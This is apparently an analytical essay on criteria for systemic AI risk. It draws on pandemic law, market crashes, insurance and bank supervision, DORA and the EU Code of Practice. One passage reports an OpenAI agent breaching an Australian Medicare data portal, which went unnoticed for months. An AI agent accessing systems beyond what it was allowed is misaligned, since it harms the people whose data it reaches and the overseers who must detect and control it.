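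The argument comes from legal research on pandemics. In *Using Complexity to Calibrate Legal Response to Covid-19*, Malcai and Shur-Ofry (2021) use the number of confirmed cases in the United Kingdom, which rose from 13 on 24 February 2020 to 677 on 9 March and 12,647 on 23 March. The total grew 52-fold in the first fortnight and 19-fold in the second. Confirmed cases depend partly on how many people are tested, so these figures measure the epidemic only roughly. Closing the borders in February could have helped to contain the disease, but by late March a few more infected travellers would have made almost no difference.

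Courts usually ask whether a restriction is proportionate to the harm it prevents, which favours mild measures while little harm is visible. Malcai and Shur-Ofry propose an "inverse proportionality test" for harm that grows exponentially. Under this test, a strict measure can be proportionate early, when the harm is least visible, and harder to defend later, when it no longer works.

They also doubt that waiting would produce much better evidence. Small differences in the early growth rate, or in how well people follow the rules, lead to very different epidemics. And when a few extreme outcomes account for most of the harm, early observations are a poor basis for estimating the total.

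The precautionary principle allows a government to restrict an activity before anyone has proved it harmful. The standard objection is that this gives up the gains from new technology to avoid harms that may never happen. Kolt and colleagues reply that when harm spreads exponentially, a cost-benefit analysis can itself favour precaution.

Suppose a provider suspects a fault in one feature. It could suspend the feature while it investigates, at a cost of €500,000 every 12 hours. The harm so far is €20,000. If the fault is real and the provider does not suspend the feature, the harm will double every 2 hours until the investigation ends.

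| Length of investigation | Cost of suspension | Harm avoided if the fault is real | Chance of a real fault at which suspension pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | €0.5 million | €1.26 million | Above 40% |
| 24 hours | €1 million | €81.9 million | Above 1.2% |

Doubling the length of the investigation doubles the cost of the suspension but multiplies the avoided harm by 65, so a much weaker suspicion is enough to justify the longer suspension. If the harm doubled only every 2 days, a 24-hour suspension would avoid about €8,000 of harm, which is less than the suspension would cost even if the suspicion were certain to be correct.

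This result assumes that the harm keeps multiplying, but real harm eventually stops growing because there are no new victims left. If the feature could cause at most €2 million of harm in total, the provider would need to be about 50% sure of the fault before a 24-hour suspension was worth its cost.

The argument also assumes that the cost of the precaution stays roughly linear, which is the weaker of its two assumptions. Suspending a model that thousands of products use could cause the drug shortage the regulator feared, because the links that spread a fault also spread the effects of a shutdown. Kolt and colleagues say only that the costs of early action are "often" linear. That is plausible for a spending limit or an extra human check, but much less so for switching off a service that hospitals depend on.

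Malcai and Shur-Ofry limit their test to risks that multiply, threaten a whole system and spread quickly. But exponential growth looks much like linear growth in its early stages, as they acknowledge, and that is when the regulator has to choose. It would therefore help to decide beforehand, from stress tests and past incidents, which kinds of failure can multiply, because an official who has to work this out during an incident will probably be too late.

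### How long four incidents took

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, published that September by two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, gives a timeline. At 14:32, an investment firm began an automated sale of about $4.1 billion of futures contracts that track a major share index. By 14:45:28, the price of these contracts had fallen by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds, and the price stabilised and began to recover. Some individual shares kept falling, and investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. The exchanges later cancelled these trades. Most prices were back to normal by about 15:00.

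No official could have assessed the situation and intervened in four and a half minutes. The pause worked because the exchange had chosen the trigger for it in advance. Kolt and colleagues similarly argue that when a faulty stock-trading tool is in wide use, manual oversight may be ineffective at that scale, and automated oversight may become necessary despite its own risks.

The CrowdStrike outage began with a faulty update to security software. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review* (2024) reports that the company released the update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. By then it had crashed computers at airlines, hospitals and banks around the world. Microsoft estimated it affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Withdrawing the update protected computers that had not yet received it, but many others could not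 start properly and staff had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike said about 99% of its Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days after the release.

A response of 78 minutes is quite fast, but the update went to customers everywhere at once. If CrowdStrike had sent it to 1% of customers first and waited two hours, the same response would have come in time for the other 99%. A provider can therefore improve the ratio by slowing the spread as well as by speeding up the response. An AI provider could do this by releasing a new version of a model to a few customers before the rest.

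The PHP flaws of October 2026 show that it can be hard to tell how fast harm will spread, even during an incident. PHP is a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites. On 21 October, its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that security researchers had found with the help of AI models (The Next Web, *PHP rushes out emergency patches*, October 2026). Word of the flaws leaked early, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026). Many people feared that attackers using AI would move faster than the fixes, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

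SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026) reports that by 26 October, attacks had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable. Nobody had reported mass exploitation by then. Site owners may have installed the fixes quickly enough to stay ahead of a fast threat, or the flaws may have been harder to exploit than people feared, in which case the threat was never very fast. A regulator who set a score from the outcome alone could not tell which explanation was right.

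The response in the Medicare case was slow. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, and the government did not learn of it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Both judgements can be right. The damage was small, but with a delay of two to four months, the government could not have limited even a slow-spreading harm.

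### Time as a criterion in insurance

Insurance regulators have had to decide whether time should count towards systemic importance. After the 2008 financial crisis, international regulators started listing the banks whose failure could damage the global financial system, and planned a similar list of insurers. Insurers replied that they had more time than banks. Depositors can demand their money immediately, whereas a fire insurer pays only after a fire, often over several years.

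The Geneva Association, a think tank whose members run the world's largest insurance companies, discussed "timing" alongside size, interconnectedness and substitutability in *Systemic Risk in Insurance* (March 2010). The report presented all four under the regulators' definition of systemic risk, so the idea of considering timing may not have started with the industry. A follow-up, *Key Financial Stability Issues in Insurance* (July 2010), explained that insurers have more time and flexibility in a crisis than banks because their payouts are slow.

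After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, reinsurers, the companies that insure other insurers, took seven quarters to pay 60% of their eventual losses. After the attack on the World Trade Center, they took 11 quarters to reach the same share. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), which sets global standards for insurance regulation, cited these figures from the Reinsurance Association of America in *Insurance and Financial Stability* (2011).

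In May 2012, the IAIS published *Global Systemically Important Insurers* (2012), a draft method for choosing these insurers. The draft quoted the association's earlier view that an insurer's financial distress usually unfolds over a long period, which gives regulators time to intervene, but it did not include time among its five categories. In its reply that July, Insurance Europe (2012), the federation of European insurers, asked for a screening process based on "size, interconnectedness, time and substitutability". It wanted regulators to apply these criteria only to activities outside traditional insurance, such as selling protection against other companies' defaults.

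The final method, IAIS's *Global Systemically Important Insurers* (2013), has no time category either, but one of its 20 indicators, worth 6.4% of the total score, includes time. This indicator adds up the money that customers can withdraw within three months without a penalty, plus half of the money they can withdraw with a penalty below 20%. An insurer with €10 billion of the first kind and €8 billion of the second would report €14 billion. The IAIS did not apply the three-month limit to the first round of data, so time initially mattered even less.

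The IAIS also considered time when it set the weights. It gave 45% of the score to non-traditional and non-insurance activities, partly because the long timeframe of ordinary insurance may not apply to them. So the supervisors largely accepted the insurers' reasoning, but they used it to choose and weight other indicators instead of scoring time separately.

The indicator measures how much money could leave within three months, but not how long a supervisor would need to stop a run. An equivalent indicator for AI would measure how fast a fault can spread but ignore differences in how quickly providers respond, even though one may detect faults in minutes and another in weeks.

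The episode also suggests some caution about who supplies the estimates. Insurers wanted time to be considered because it would make them look safer, and an AI provider would have the same reason to describe its possible failures as slow. Typical speeds can also mislead. In Singapore, customers of the life insurer AIA queued to cash in their policies on 16 September 2008, a day after the bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, because they feared that AIA's parent company would fail next. Few cashed in and AIA had enough money, but the queue formed within a day at a company whose obligations stretched over decades.

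Regulators have since abandoned the annual list of systemically important insurers. The Financial Stability Board (2025) reaffirmed its 2022 decision to rely instead on the IAIS's broader assessments of risk in the sector.

### Slow harms and irreversible ones

The main objection to time sensitivity as a criterion is that some of the most serious systemic harms take years to develop. People may lose skills they no longer practise, or a few companies may gain so much power that governments cannot easily act against them.

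There is already some evidence of lost skills. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres where doctors had started using AI to find growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4% in the three months afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may explain the fall, but a fall of this size is worrying. Each doctor would have found it hard to notice, because a missed growth does not appear in that day's records.

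The ratio can capture slow harm if it counts the time taken by the whole response. Suppose pharmacists who rely on AI lose half of their remaining skill at checking doses every three years. If detecting the loss takes a year, agreeing on a remedy takes another year and retraining enough people takes four, the response takes six years and the ratio is 2. Pharmacists lose three-quarters of the skill before the remedy works. A power failure that spreads in seconds could have a much lower ratio if automatic equipment isolates it in milliseconds.

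This answers the objection in principle, but slow harms remain harder to score because they often have no clear starting point from which to measure the response. People may also disagree about whether a change is harmful. For example, a pharmacist who spends less time checking doses has more time for patients.

When the harm is concentration of power, the response gets slower as the harm grows. A government that has used one company's AI for a year might be able to replace it within months. After ten years, few officials may be able to work without the system and few rival suppliers may be left, so replacing it could take most of a decade. A regulator who measured the response time in the first year would badly underestimate the risk.

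Reversibility is therefore a serious alternative to speed as a test, and it selects different cases. The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose safety chapter came from working groups chaired by Samwald, Bengio and Schaake, lists it separately from "high velocity" among the features that contribute to systemic risk. It describes harm as difficult to reverse if it takes extraordinary effort, resources or time to undo.

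| | Easy to reverse | Hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Mistaken share trades that an exchange can cancel | Medical records that thieves have copied and sold |
| Slow | Duplicate orders that build up over months and that clerks can delete | Skills that disappear when the last experienced staff retire |

A law could select cases by speed, which would cover both in the top row, or by reversibility, which would cover both in the right-hand column. Reversibility is the better test when resources for enforcement are limited. The 2010 flash crash did little lasting damage because exchanges cancelled trades, but if hospital staff lose their skills, hospitals could be unable to cope with an outage years later.

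But reversibility also has weaknesses as a test. A service can recover completely while some of the harm to its users is permanent, as when patients die during a one-day outage. Officials may not know until long afterwards whether they can undo a harm, so the test is not much help in deciding how urgently to act.

The two ideas work better combined, by asking whether the response can arrive before the harm becomes irreversible. If thieves need ten minutes to copy the medical records and the hospital needs 12 hours to stop them, the ratio of response time to available time is 72. If the last experienced pharmacists will retire in ten years and retraining takes six, the ratio is 0.6, so a government that starts now would succeed with four years to spare. If an exchange can cancel trades the next day, the deadline is much later than the crash, and the risk looks correspondingly smaller.

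### Reporting deadlines

Companies that sign the Code of Practice must send a first report on a serious incident to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, within 2 to 15 days. The table shows how much the harm would grow in that time if it doubled every 2 days.

| What the model led to | Deadline for the first report | Growth by the deadline |
|---|---|---|
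| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 times |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | About 6 times |
| A person's death | 10 days | 32 times |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breaches of fundamental rights | 15 days | About 180 times |

If the harm doubled every 2 hours, it could double 24 times before even the two-day deadline, growing to nearly 17 million times its original size. In practice, it would reach everyone it could well before the first report was due. The 2010 crash was over in half an hour, and CrowdStrike withdrew its update in 78 minutes. In the PHP case, attackers had broken into the decoy servers within five days of the fixes, and a company has the same five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

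The deadlines also start only when a company becomes aware of its model's involvement, so a company that takes three months to notice a breach can still report on time. The Code requires companies to look for incidents, for example by following media reports and research, but it sets no time limit for finding them. The Code would not have closed the gap in the Medicare case either, because reports go to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities under EU law. It gives Australia no right to be told about a breach of its own portal.

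Another problem with the two-day deadline is that it applies only to disruption that is both serious and "irreversible". If a faulty AI model caused an outage like CrowdStrike's, the affected companies could restore nearly all of their computers within ten days. Read literally, the deadline would not cover this disruption, and the provider might have 10 or 15 days to report it, depending on whether anyone had died. Reversibility may be a good test of which risks deserve extra duties, but it is a poor test of which incidents need an urgent report, since nobody can be sure on the second day what will be permanent. Dropping the word "irreversible" from this deadline would solve the problem with little downside.

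Reports that come too late to stop an incident can still help prevent the next one. The Code requires an update at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days after that. Companies must also report any related patterns they have found, such as data on near misses. A company could therefore disclose a hundred wrong orders that clerks happened to cancel, but only after a similar error had caused serious harm.

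## How bank regulators turn such criteria into a score

For more than ten years, bank supervisors have combined several criteria for systemic importance into a single score. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international banking standards, scores the world's largest banks every year. The Financial Stability Board then publishes a list of those whose failure could seriously damage the global financial system. Banks on the list must hold extra capital, which is mostly shareholders' money and absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything.

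### Thirteen indicators and one score

Under the rules in force since 2021, set out in the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks*, five categories count for 20% each: size, cross-border activity, interconnectedness, substitutability and complexity. Substitutability means how easily other banks could take over a bank's services, though a high score means that they could not. The categories contain 13 indicators, such as the value of the payments a bank processes. For each one, supervisors compare the bank with a sample that includes the 75 largest banks in the world:

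Indicator score = 10,000 × bank's figure ÷ total for all banks in the sample

A bank with 3% of the sample's total exposures (roughly, assets and commitments) scores 300 for size. Each category score is the average of its indicators, except that two of the four substitutability indicators count double. The overall score is the average of the five category scores.

The December 2019 version of the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* works through the calculation for an invented bank.

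| Category | The bank's share of the sample total | Category score |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 2.5% of exposures | 250 |
| Interconnectedness | 3% of claims on other financial firms, 1.25% of debts to them, 2% of securities issued | 208.3 |
| Substitutability | 5% of payments, 20% of securities held for customers, 0.1% of share and bond issues underwritten | 836.7, cut to a maximum of 500 |
| Complexity | 3.75% of privately negotiated derivatives, 4% of securities held for trading or sale, 4% of hard-to-value assets | 391.7 |
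| Cross-border activity | 0.75% of foreign claims, 0.5% of foreign debts | 62.5 |

The five scores add up to 1,412.5. Their average is 282.5, which the Committee rounds up to 283. The example predates the newest indicator, trading volume. Adding that indicator would not change the result, because the bank's payments and customer securities alone put its substitutability score above the cap.

Any bank that scores 130 or more goes on the list, in one of five "buckets" that determine how much extra capital it needs. The bank counts below are for the list of 25 November 2026 and come from a Chinese business news report, 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026).

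| Score | Extra capital, as a share of risk-weighted assets | Banks in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 130–229 | 1.0% | 16 |
| 230–329 | 1.5% | 7 |
| 330–429 | 2.0% | 5 |
| 430–529 | 2.5% | 1 (JPMorgan Chase) |
| 530–629 | 3.5% | 0 |

Risk-weighted assets are a bank's assets added up so that risky loans count for more than safe ones. If the invented bank has €800 billion of them, its score of 283 means it must hold €12 billion of extra capital. This requirement rises with the score from bucket to bucket, whereas the AI Act puts the same category of duties on every model above its threshold.

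Supervisors can override the formula by adding a bank that scores below 130 or moving one to a different bucket. The Committee expects this to be rare and requires well-documented evidence. A supervisor needs a stronger case to lower the requirement for a bank from its own country than to raise it, and the reverse applies to foreign banks. The Committee says this is because it sets minimum standards, but the rule also looks like a useful guard against favouritism. An AI regulator would need a similar rule if it had to judge its own country's leading AI company.

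### Damage, not likelihood

The score measures how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely the bank is to fail. Two banks with identical shares get identical scores even if one lends carefully and the other recklessly. Regulators address likelihood afterwards by requiring extra capital, which is meant to make the most damaging failures less likely.

This separation would suit AI in one respect. Nobody has enough past cases to estimate how often a widely used model will fail badly, but a regulator can find out which hospitals would be in trouble if it did. But a provider could lower its score only by having fewer people depend on its model, not by making the model safer. A regulator would have to reward safety another way, for example by imposing lighter duties on providers whose models test well.

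"Complexity" means something different in this method than it has so far. The Committee includes it because a complex bank takes more time and money to wind up. One of the three indicators of complexity is Level 3 assets, such as private equity investments. *G-SIB denominators and scores dynamics* (Libertucci, Araujo and colleagues, 2024) describes these assets as rarely traded, so banks have to estimate their value with models and subjective assumptions. Another indicator is the face value of derivatives that the bank has agreed privately with other parties rather than traded on an exchange.

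None of this measures non-linear effects. The remaining indicator, securities held for trading or sale, comes closest, since a failing bank may have to sell them in a fire sale. But a bank with twice as many securities gets twice the indicator score, so the formula can't represent a point at which falling prices start to bring down other banks. Basel's complexity category has more in common with time sensitivity, because the response to a bank's failure is slow when the bank takes years to wind up. A regulator who copied the category into an AI law under the same name would not be measuring feedback loops and thresholds.

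### Year-end figures and the cap on substitutability

The scores are based on figures from the end of the previous financial year (Basel Committee, 2025). A bank can therefore lower its score by shrinking for a few days around its year-end, a practice supervisors call window dressing.

Suppose a bank scores 232, and the sample totals are those in the Committee's example. Over the New Year it lends €33 billion less to other financial firms. Its interconnectedness score falls by 11 points and its size score by about 4, which lowers the overall score by 3 points. At 229 the bank drops into the lowest bucket, and if it has €800 billion of risk-weighted assets, it needs €4 billion less capital. It can resume this lending in January, and it is just as important to the system for the rest of the year.

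In March 2024, the Committee proposed that banks report averages over the year instead of year-end figures, but the results it published in November 2025 still used year-end figures. An AI regulator could avoid the problem from the start by not asking for figures from a single known date. The Digital Services Act already does this by averaging monthly users over six months.

In 2013, the Committee also found that the formula itself gave substitutability more influence than intended over the scores of banks that dominate payments, underwriting or custody (looking after other investors' securities). It therefore limited the category to 500 points. Without the limit, the invented bank would score 350 and need 2% extra capital, or €16 billion instead of €12 billion.

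The limit stops one unusual business from dominating the score, but it also hides differences between banks that exceed it. The invented bank could double its share of custody from 20% to 40% without raising its score, although it would become much harder to replace. The Committee said it would look for a way to remove the limit, but the rules still included it in August 2026. The limit would be a bad feature to copy for AI. The ordering software in the drug-supply network described earlier had only two customers, and it was dangerous because it was hard to replace.

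In 2018 the Committee also agreed to add trading volume as an indicator, extend several indicators to banks' insurance subsidiaries and redefine cross-border activity. These changes were delayed during the pandemic and first affected the scores based on end-2021 data. Reviews take place every three years, which is reasonable for banks but would be slow for AI.

Capital requirements also take effect late. Listed banks first faced them in January 2016, and they were based on figures from the end of 2013. An AI provider could have replaced its model several times over that period.

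### Did the scores fall?

Between 2013 and 2022, the average score of listed banks fell by 12 points, or 5%, while the average for other banks in the sample rose by 1.5 points. Lower complexity accounted for 8.5 of the 12 points. Because the list changed slightly over the years, Libertucci and colleagues also tracked individual banks. By 2022, scores had fallen for 18 of the 27 banks that were on the list in 2013 and risen for 24 of the 34 that were not.

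The rules were meant to produce this fall, but the fall does not prove that they worked. Banks with unusually high scores in 2013 would probably have drifted back towards the average even without the rules. Some may also have moved assets out of the hard-to-value category because better price information was available, and year-end window dressing could account for part of the fall. Libertucci and colleagues did find, using statistical analysis, that listed banks had adjusted their balance sheets in ways broadly consistent with the incentives. They also cite earlier research in which the less profitable listed banks reduced their scores while the more profitable ones showed no similar change.

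A bank's score is its share of the sample's total, so it can fall even if the bank grows. The sample's total exposures grew by about 55% between 2013 and 2022, so a bank whose exposures grew by the same percentage kept the same score for size. Part of the fall in listed banks' complexity scores, however, came from an actual reduction in their holdings of privately negotiated derivatives, which fell by 10.5% while other banks in the sample increased theirs by 30%.

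Some of the business may have moved to banks that the score does not cover. Libertucci and colleagues added banks with exposures above €200 billion but too small for the main sample. The share of hard-to-value assets at these banks rose from 2% to 14%. Part of that increase came from more banks crossing the fixed euro threshold, so it is not clear evidence of avoidance. Still, an AI regulator who scored only the largest providers would also need to watch the next tier.

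In 2026, BNP Paribas went up a bucket and the Japanese group MUFG went down one. According to 第一财经, the Financial Stability Board said complexity had the largest effect on the changes in scores.

### Why insurers lost their list

As the previous section described, international supervisors built a similar score for insurers and later gave up the annual list, for a reason that matters for AI. Scoring individual firms identifies the one whose failure would do the most damage, but insurers can also cause trouble together when none of them is about to fail. If fifty medium-sized insurers have to sell the same bonds in the same week, the price may collapse even though each insurer would score low. Supervisors now look at such shared exposures across the sector as well as at individual firms.

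Supervisors still list some insurers. In November 2025, the Financial Stability Board published a list of insurers subject to standards on planning for their own failure, according to a notice accompanying its *2025 List of Global Systemically Important Banks (G-SIBs)* (2025). So supervisors use a list when the duty concerns a single firm, and review the whole sector when the danger comes from many firms acting alike.

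Both approaches would be useful for AI. A list makes sense for a provider that thousands of businesses cannot replace, but it would miss the five rival providers in the earlier example, whose models all share one mistake.

### What financial authorities do about AI

European financial authorities have studied AI as a source of systemic risk but have not produced a score for it. In their December 2025 report, the ESRB's scientific advisers compare eleven existing features of AI with five sources of financial systemic risk. They find that difficulty of monitoring contributes to all five sources, and that concentration among a few providers and the use of similar models each contribute to four.

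The advisers point out that a feature linked to two sources could be worse than one linked to four, because these counts leave out how strong each effect is. They also use "complexity" in yet another sense, to mean the difficulty of explaining why an AI system produced a given output. They link it to only one source, on the grounds that customers might suddenly withdraw their money if they discover a flaw nobody can explain.

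If many banks rely on one AI model, a flaw or a corrupt data update could make them all fail at once. Traditional stress tests use tables of interbank lending, which would not capture this risk well. The Basel score has the same weakness, because two banks that never do business with each other could approve loans with the same faulty model without any change in their interconnectedness scores.

The advisers note that financial supervisors can regulate only how banks and investors use AI, not the main companies developing it. Among other measures, they recommend adjusting capital requirements, strengthening the automatic trading halts on exchanges, and labelling financial products that use AI. They also warn that an AI failure in a power grid or telecoms network could stop digital payments and lead to a financial crisis. A score based on AI use within finance would miss this kind of failure.

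The Financial Stability Board's 2025 advice on monitoring AI likewise gives authorities indicators to track but no formula for combining them. In the case study mentioned earlier, the indicators cover criticality, concentration and substitutability. An authority might, for example, track the share of banks that depend on the same model for fraud detection. This is less ambitious than a score but probably right for now, because a precise total would suggest that authorities know how to weight the indicators.

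The EU does have a way to bring technology companies under financial supervision. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, lets supervisors designate a technology supplier as critical to finance. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) lists four criteria:

- the impact on the financial system if the supplier suffered a large-scale failure
- the systemic importance of the financial firms that rely on it
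- how heavily the banking, insurance and securities sectors each depend on it
- how easily those firms could replace it

Financial firms must keep registers of their contracts with technology suppliers, and supervisors use these registers to work out which suppliers matter most. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), a statement from the EU's securities regulator, says that suppliers can contest the assessment before the final decision.

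Designated suppliers must show that they manage their technology risks properly. Supervisors can recommend changes and publicise a refusal to make them. As a last resort, they can require financial firms to stop using the service.

The first designations, in November 2025, covered 19 companies. ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Bloomberg and SAP, but no company that specialises in developing AI models. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that such companies would probably meet the criteria in future. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had still not been designated and that officials gave no timetable. Marc Andries, who helps direct DORA oversight, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in joining the system.

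Supervisors still have some oversight of AI in finance. Google and Microsoft sell AI models through their cloud services, and supervisors can examine how a designated company manages its subcontractors. If a bank uses an OpenAI model through Microsoft, supervisors can check how Microsoft handles the risk, but they have no direct power over OpenAI.

### What carries over to AI

The bank method depends on balance sheets, which record in euros what each bank owns and owes. But an AI provider's accounts record what customers pay, which is a poor measure of how much those customers depend on the service. For example, a wholesaler might pay €200 a month for the model that orders a country's insulin, while an advertising agency pays €200,000 a month for one that writes slogans.

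Banks also make it easy to add things up. The indicators themselves can be quite different, since each becomes a share before supervisors average them, but every bank has to report a given indicator in the same unit. AI has several possible units, and they can give opposite answers. Suppose three providers supply the whole market:

| Provider | Share of all text generated | Share of business customers | Share of hospitals' essential tasks |
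|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60% | 20% | 10% |
| Q | 35% | 70% | 20% |
| R | 5% | 10% | 70% |

Each column has a different leader. An equal-weighted average gives P 30%, Q about 42% and R about 28%, so R comes last even though its failure would disrupt most of the hospitals. Basel's equal weights are also a convention, chosen for a method the Committee describes as relatively simple. Equal weighting does less harm with banks because a very large bank tends to score high on many indicators at once.

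Calculating a share also requires an agreed total. The Basel sample is a list of known banks, all of which report to a supervisor. For AI, someone would have to decide whether the total includes models that people download and run on their own computers, where no provider can count the use. If people used those models as much as the ones sold online, including them would cut a company's share from 40% to 20% and halve its score, even though just as many people relied on it.

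Even the word "failure" is less definite for AI models than for banks. Bank supervisors mostly use it to mean that a bank can no longer meet its obligations. An AI model can go offline, give wrong answers while appearing to work, or help someone carry out an attack. Each would hurt different people, so one score for "damage from failure" would mix them together. It would be better to score outages and errors separately, as in the drug-supply example, where model B was harmless on one and dangerous on the other.

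DORA's registers are the part of financial regulation most worth copying. They start with the organisations that would suffer from a failure and show which of them share a supplier. No provider's own user count can show this. Hospitals, electricity companies and drug wholesalers could keep similar registers of the AI they use for essential tasks. Each entry would have to name the underlying model as well as the company that sold the product. Otherwise, two wholesalers could list different software companies, and nobody would notice that both products rely on model B.

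## Combining the criteria into one decision

A register of AI suppliers might show that every drug wholesaler in a country depends on one model. A regulator would still have to combine that fact with evidence about complexity and time sensitivity to decide whether the risk is systemic. There are four simple ways to do this, and they can give different answers for the same system.

### Four rules and their errors

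The strictest rule requires a system to meet every criterion. It seldom flags harmless systems, but it misses dangerous systems that fail just one criterion. Suppose every hospital in a country orders drugs through one program that nobody could replace within a month. If the harm from an outage grew in proportion to its length, the program would fail the complexity test, even though an outage would be highly systemic.

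The most inclusive rule counts a risk as systemic if it meets any one criterion. It would cover the ordering program, but also the software that moves a robot arm in a single factory. The arm can injure someone before anybody reacts, so it scores high for time sensitivity, yet nothing outside the factory depends on it.

Measurement errors affect these two rules in opposite ways. If each of the three tests is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, a regulator who requires all three would miss 27% of the systems that meet them all, while a regulator who accepts any one would wrongly include 27% of the systems that meet none.

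A weighted score avoids both extremes and ranks systems, so duties can rise with the score, as they do for banks. Its weakness is that a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another. A system that scores 10, 10 and 0 has the same average as one that scores 7, 7 and 6. Multiplying the scores removes this problem because a single zero makes the product zero, but the rule becomes nearly as strict as requiring every criterion.

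The last option is a gate, a condition that a system must meet before the other criteria count. Gates save work but can exclude dangerous systems. Suppose a regulator faces 1,000 systems, of which 20 are systemic, and a quick first test reduces the 1,000 to 50. If only 12 of the 20 are among those 50, the regulator will miss the other eight, however good the later assessment is. A gate should therefore be easy to check and should seldom exclude a dangerous system, though the second is much harder to achieve.

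### The gate in the Code of Practice

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* applies one test to models and another to the individual risks those models might pose. Its safety chapter covers only general-purpose models that already have systemic-risk status under Article 51 of the AI Act. Appendix 1.2 sets out the test for individual risks, listing three "essential" characteristics of a systemic risk and six "contributing" ones.

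| Characteristic of the risk | Status | Closest criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Specific to high-impact capabilities | Essential | None |
| Significant impact on the EU market | Essential | None |
| Impact can spread at scale across the value chain | Essential | Interconnectivity |
| Increases with the model's capabilities | Contributing | None |
| Increases with the model's reach | Contributing | Interconnectivity, in part |
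| High velocity | Contributing | Time sensitivity |
| Compounding or cascading | Contributing | Complexity and interconnectivity |
| Difficult or impossible to reverse | Contributing | None |
| Asymmetric impact, where a few actors or events cause disproportionate harm | Contributing | Complexity |

The three essential characteristics come from the Act's definition of systemic risk, and a risk that lacks any one of them does not qualify as systemic. Complexity and time sensitivity appear only among the contributing characteristics, for which the appendix sets no weights and no minimum number.

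Signatories, the companies that have signed the Code, use the list when they identify a model's systemic risks:

1. They list risks the model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. They take into account past incidents, near misses and anything relevant that the AI Office has told them.
2. They analyse the nature of each risk, using the characteristics in the table, and its sources, such as the model's access to tools.
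3. They decide which of these risks are systemic.
4. They add four risks that the Code specifies in advance: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

The contributing characteristics can affect only the third step. They cannot bring another model under the safety chapter, and a signatory cannot use them to remove any of the four specified risks. Once a risk is on the list, the signatory must write scenarios for it, test the model, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the signatory must reduce the risk before going ahead, which can mean restricting or withdrawing the model.

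Suppose a signatory's most advanced model can run parts of a power grid, and its engineers worry that a mistake could spread within seconds. Speed and cascading effects would be good reasons to call this risk systemic. The signatory would then have to define the level of risk it accepts. For the four specified risks, it must define levels in terms of the model's capabilities. For other risks, it can use different criteria if capability levels are unsuitable, so it could set a maximum time for disconnecting the model from the grid. The Code allows such a time-based test but doesn't require one.

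Signatories must explain their reasoning to the AI Office in a report on each model, but two companies could still agree that a risk is fast and cascading and disagree about whether it is systemic. *Fitting "Systemic Risks" into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*, an essay on the site AI-Regulation, raises the concern that providers could exploit the imprecise wording that the Code inherits from the Act. The AI Office can limit the problem by publishing information about particular cascading risks. Signatories must then take that information into account, but they need not agree with it.

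### Why a fast, cascading risk can fall outside

The dosing error could fail either of two tests for systemic risk. The Code's safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models, so it would not cover an error made by an ordinary model, even if every wholesaler in Europe depended on that model. If one of the most advanced models made the error, it would still have to be "specific to high-impact capabilities", and confusing micrograms with milligrams does not seem to be.

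Hacker and colleagues set out three ways to read the word "specific":

- The whole category of risk must be specific to the most advanced models. Dosing errors would fail, because older models make them too. So would cyberattacks, since older models can also help attackers to some extent.
- The level of risk must be significantly higher in the most advanced models than in others.
- The risk must come from a capability that the most advanced models have, even if other models share it. Dosing errors would probably pass, because they come from generating text.

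They would prefer the last reading but conclude that the second prevails, partly because under the Commission's guidelines only the most advanced models have high-impact capabilities.

The result of the second reading depends on whether a provider counts errors per prescription or in total. The total is the better measure for systemic risk, because a shortage depends on how many orders are wrong. Suppose an older model makes 10 unit errors per million prescriptions and the newest model makes 2, but the newest model handles ten times as many prescriptions. Judged by the error rate, the risk seems not to be specific to the newest model, even though that model makes twice as many errors in total. A provider that wanted to leave the risk off its list would presumably cite the rate.

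### How the list changed between drafts

Earlier drafts gave the three criteria a larger role. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had three groups of considerations for identifying systemic risks. One came from the Act's definition. Another covered the nature of the risk: high velocity, compounding or cascading effects, irreversibility and asymmetric impact. The last was practical, and included whether major international reports recognised the risk and whether a provider could assess it. The draft encouraged signatories to use all these considerations to find further risks, and gave none of them priority.

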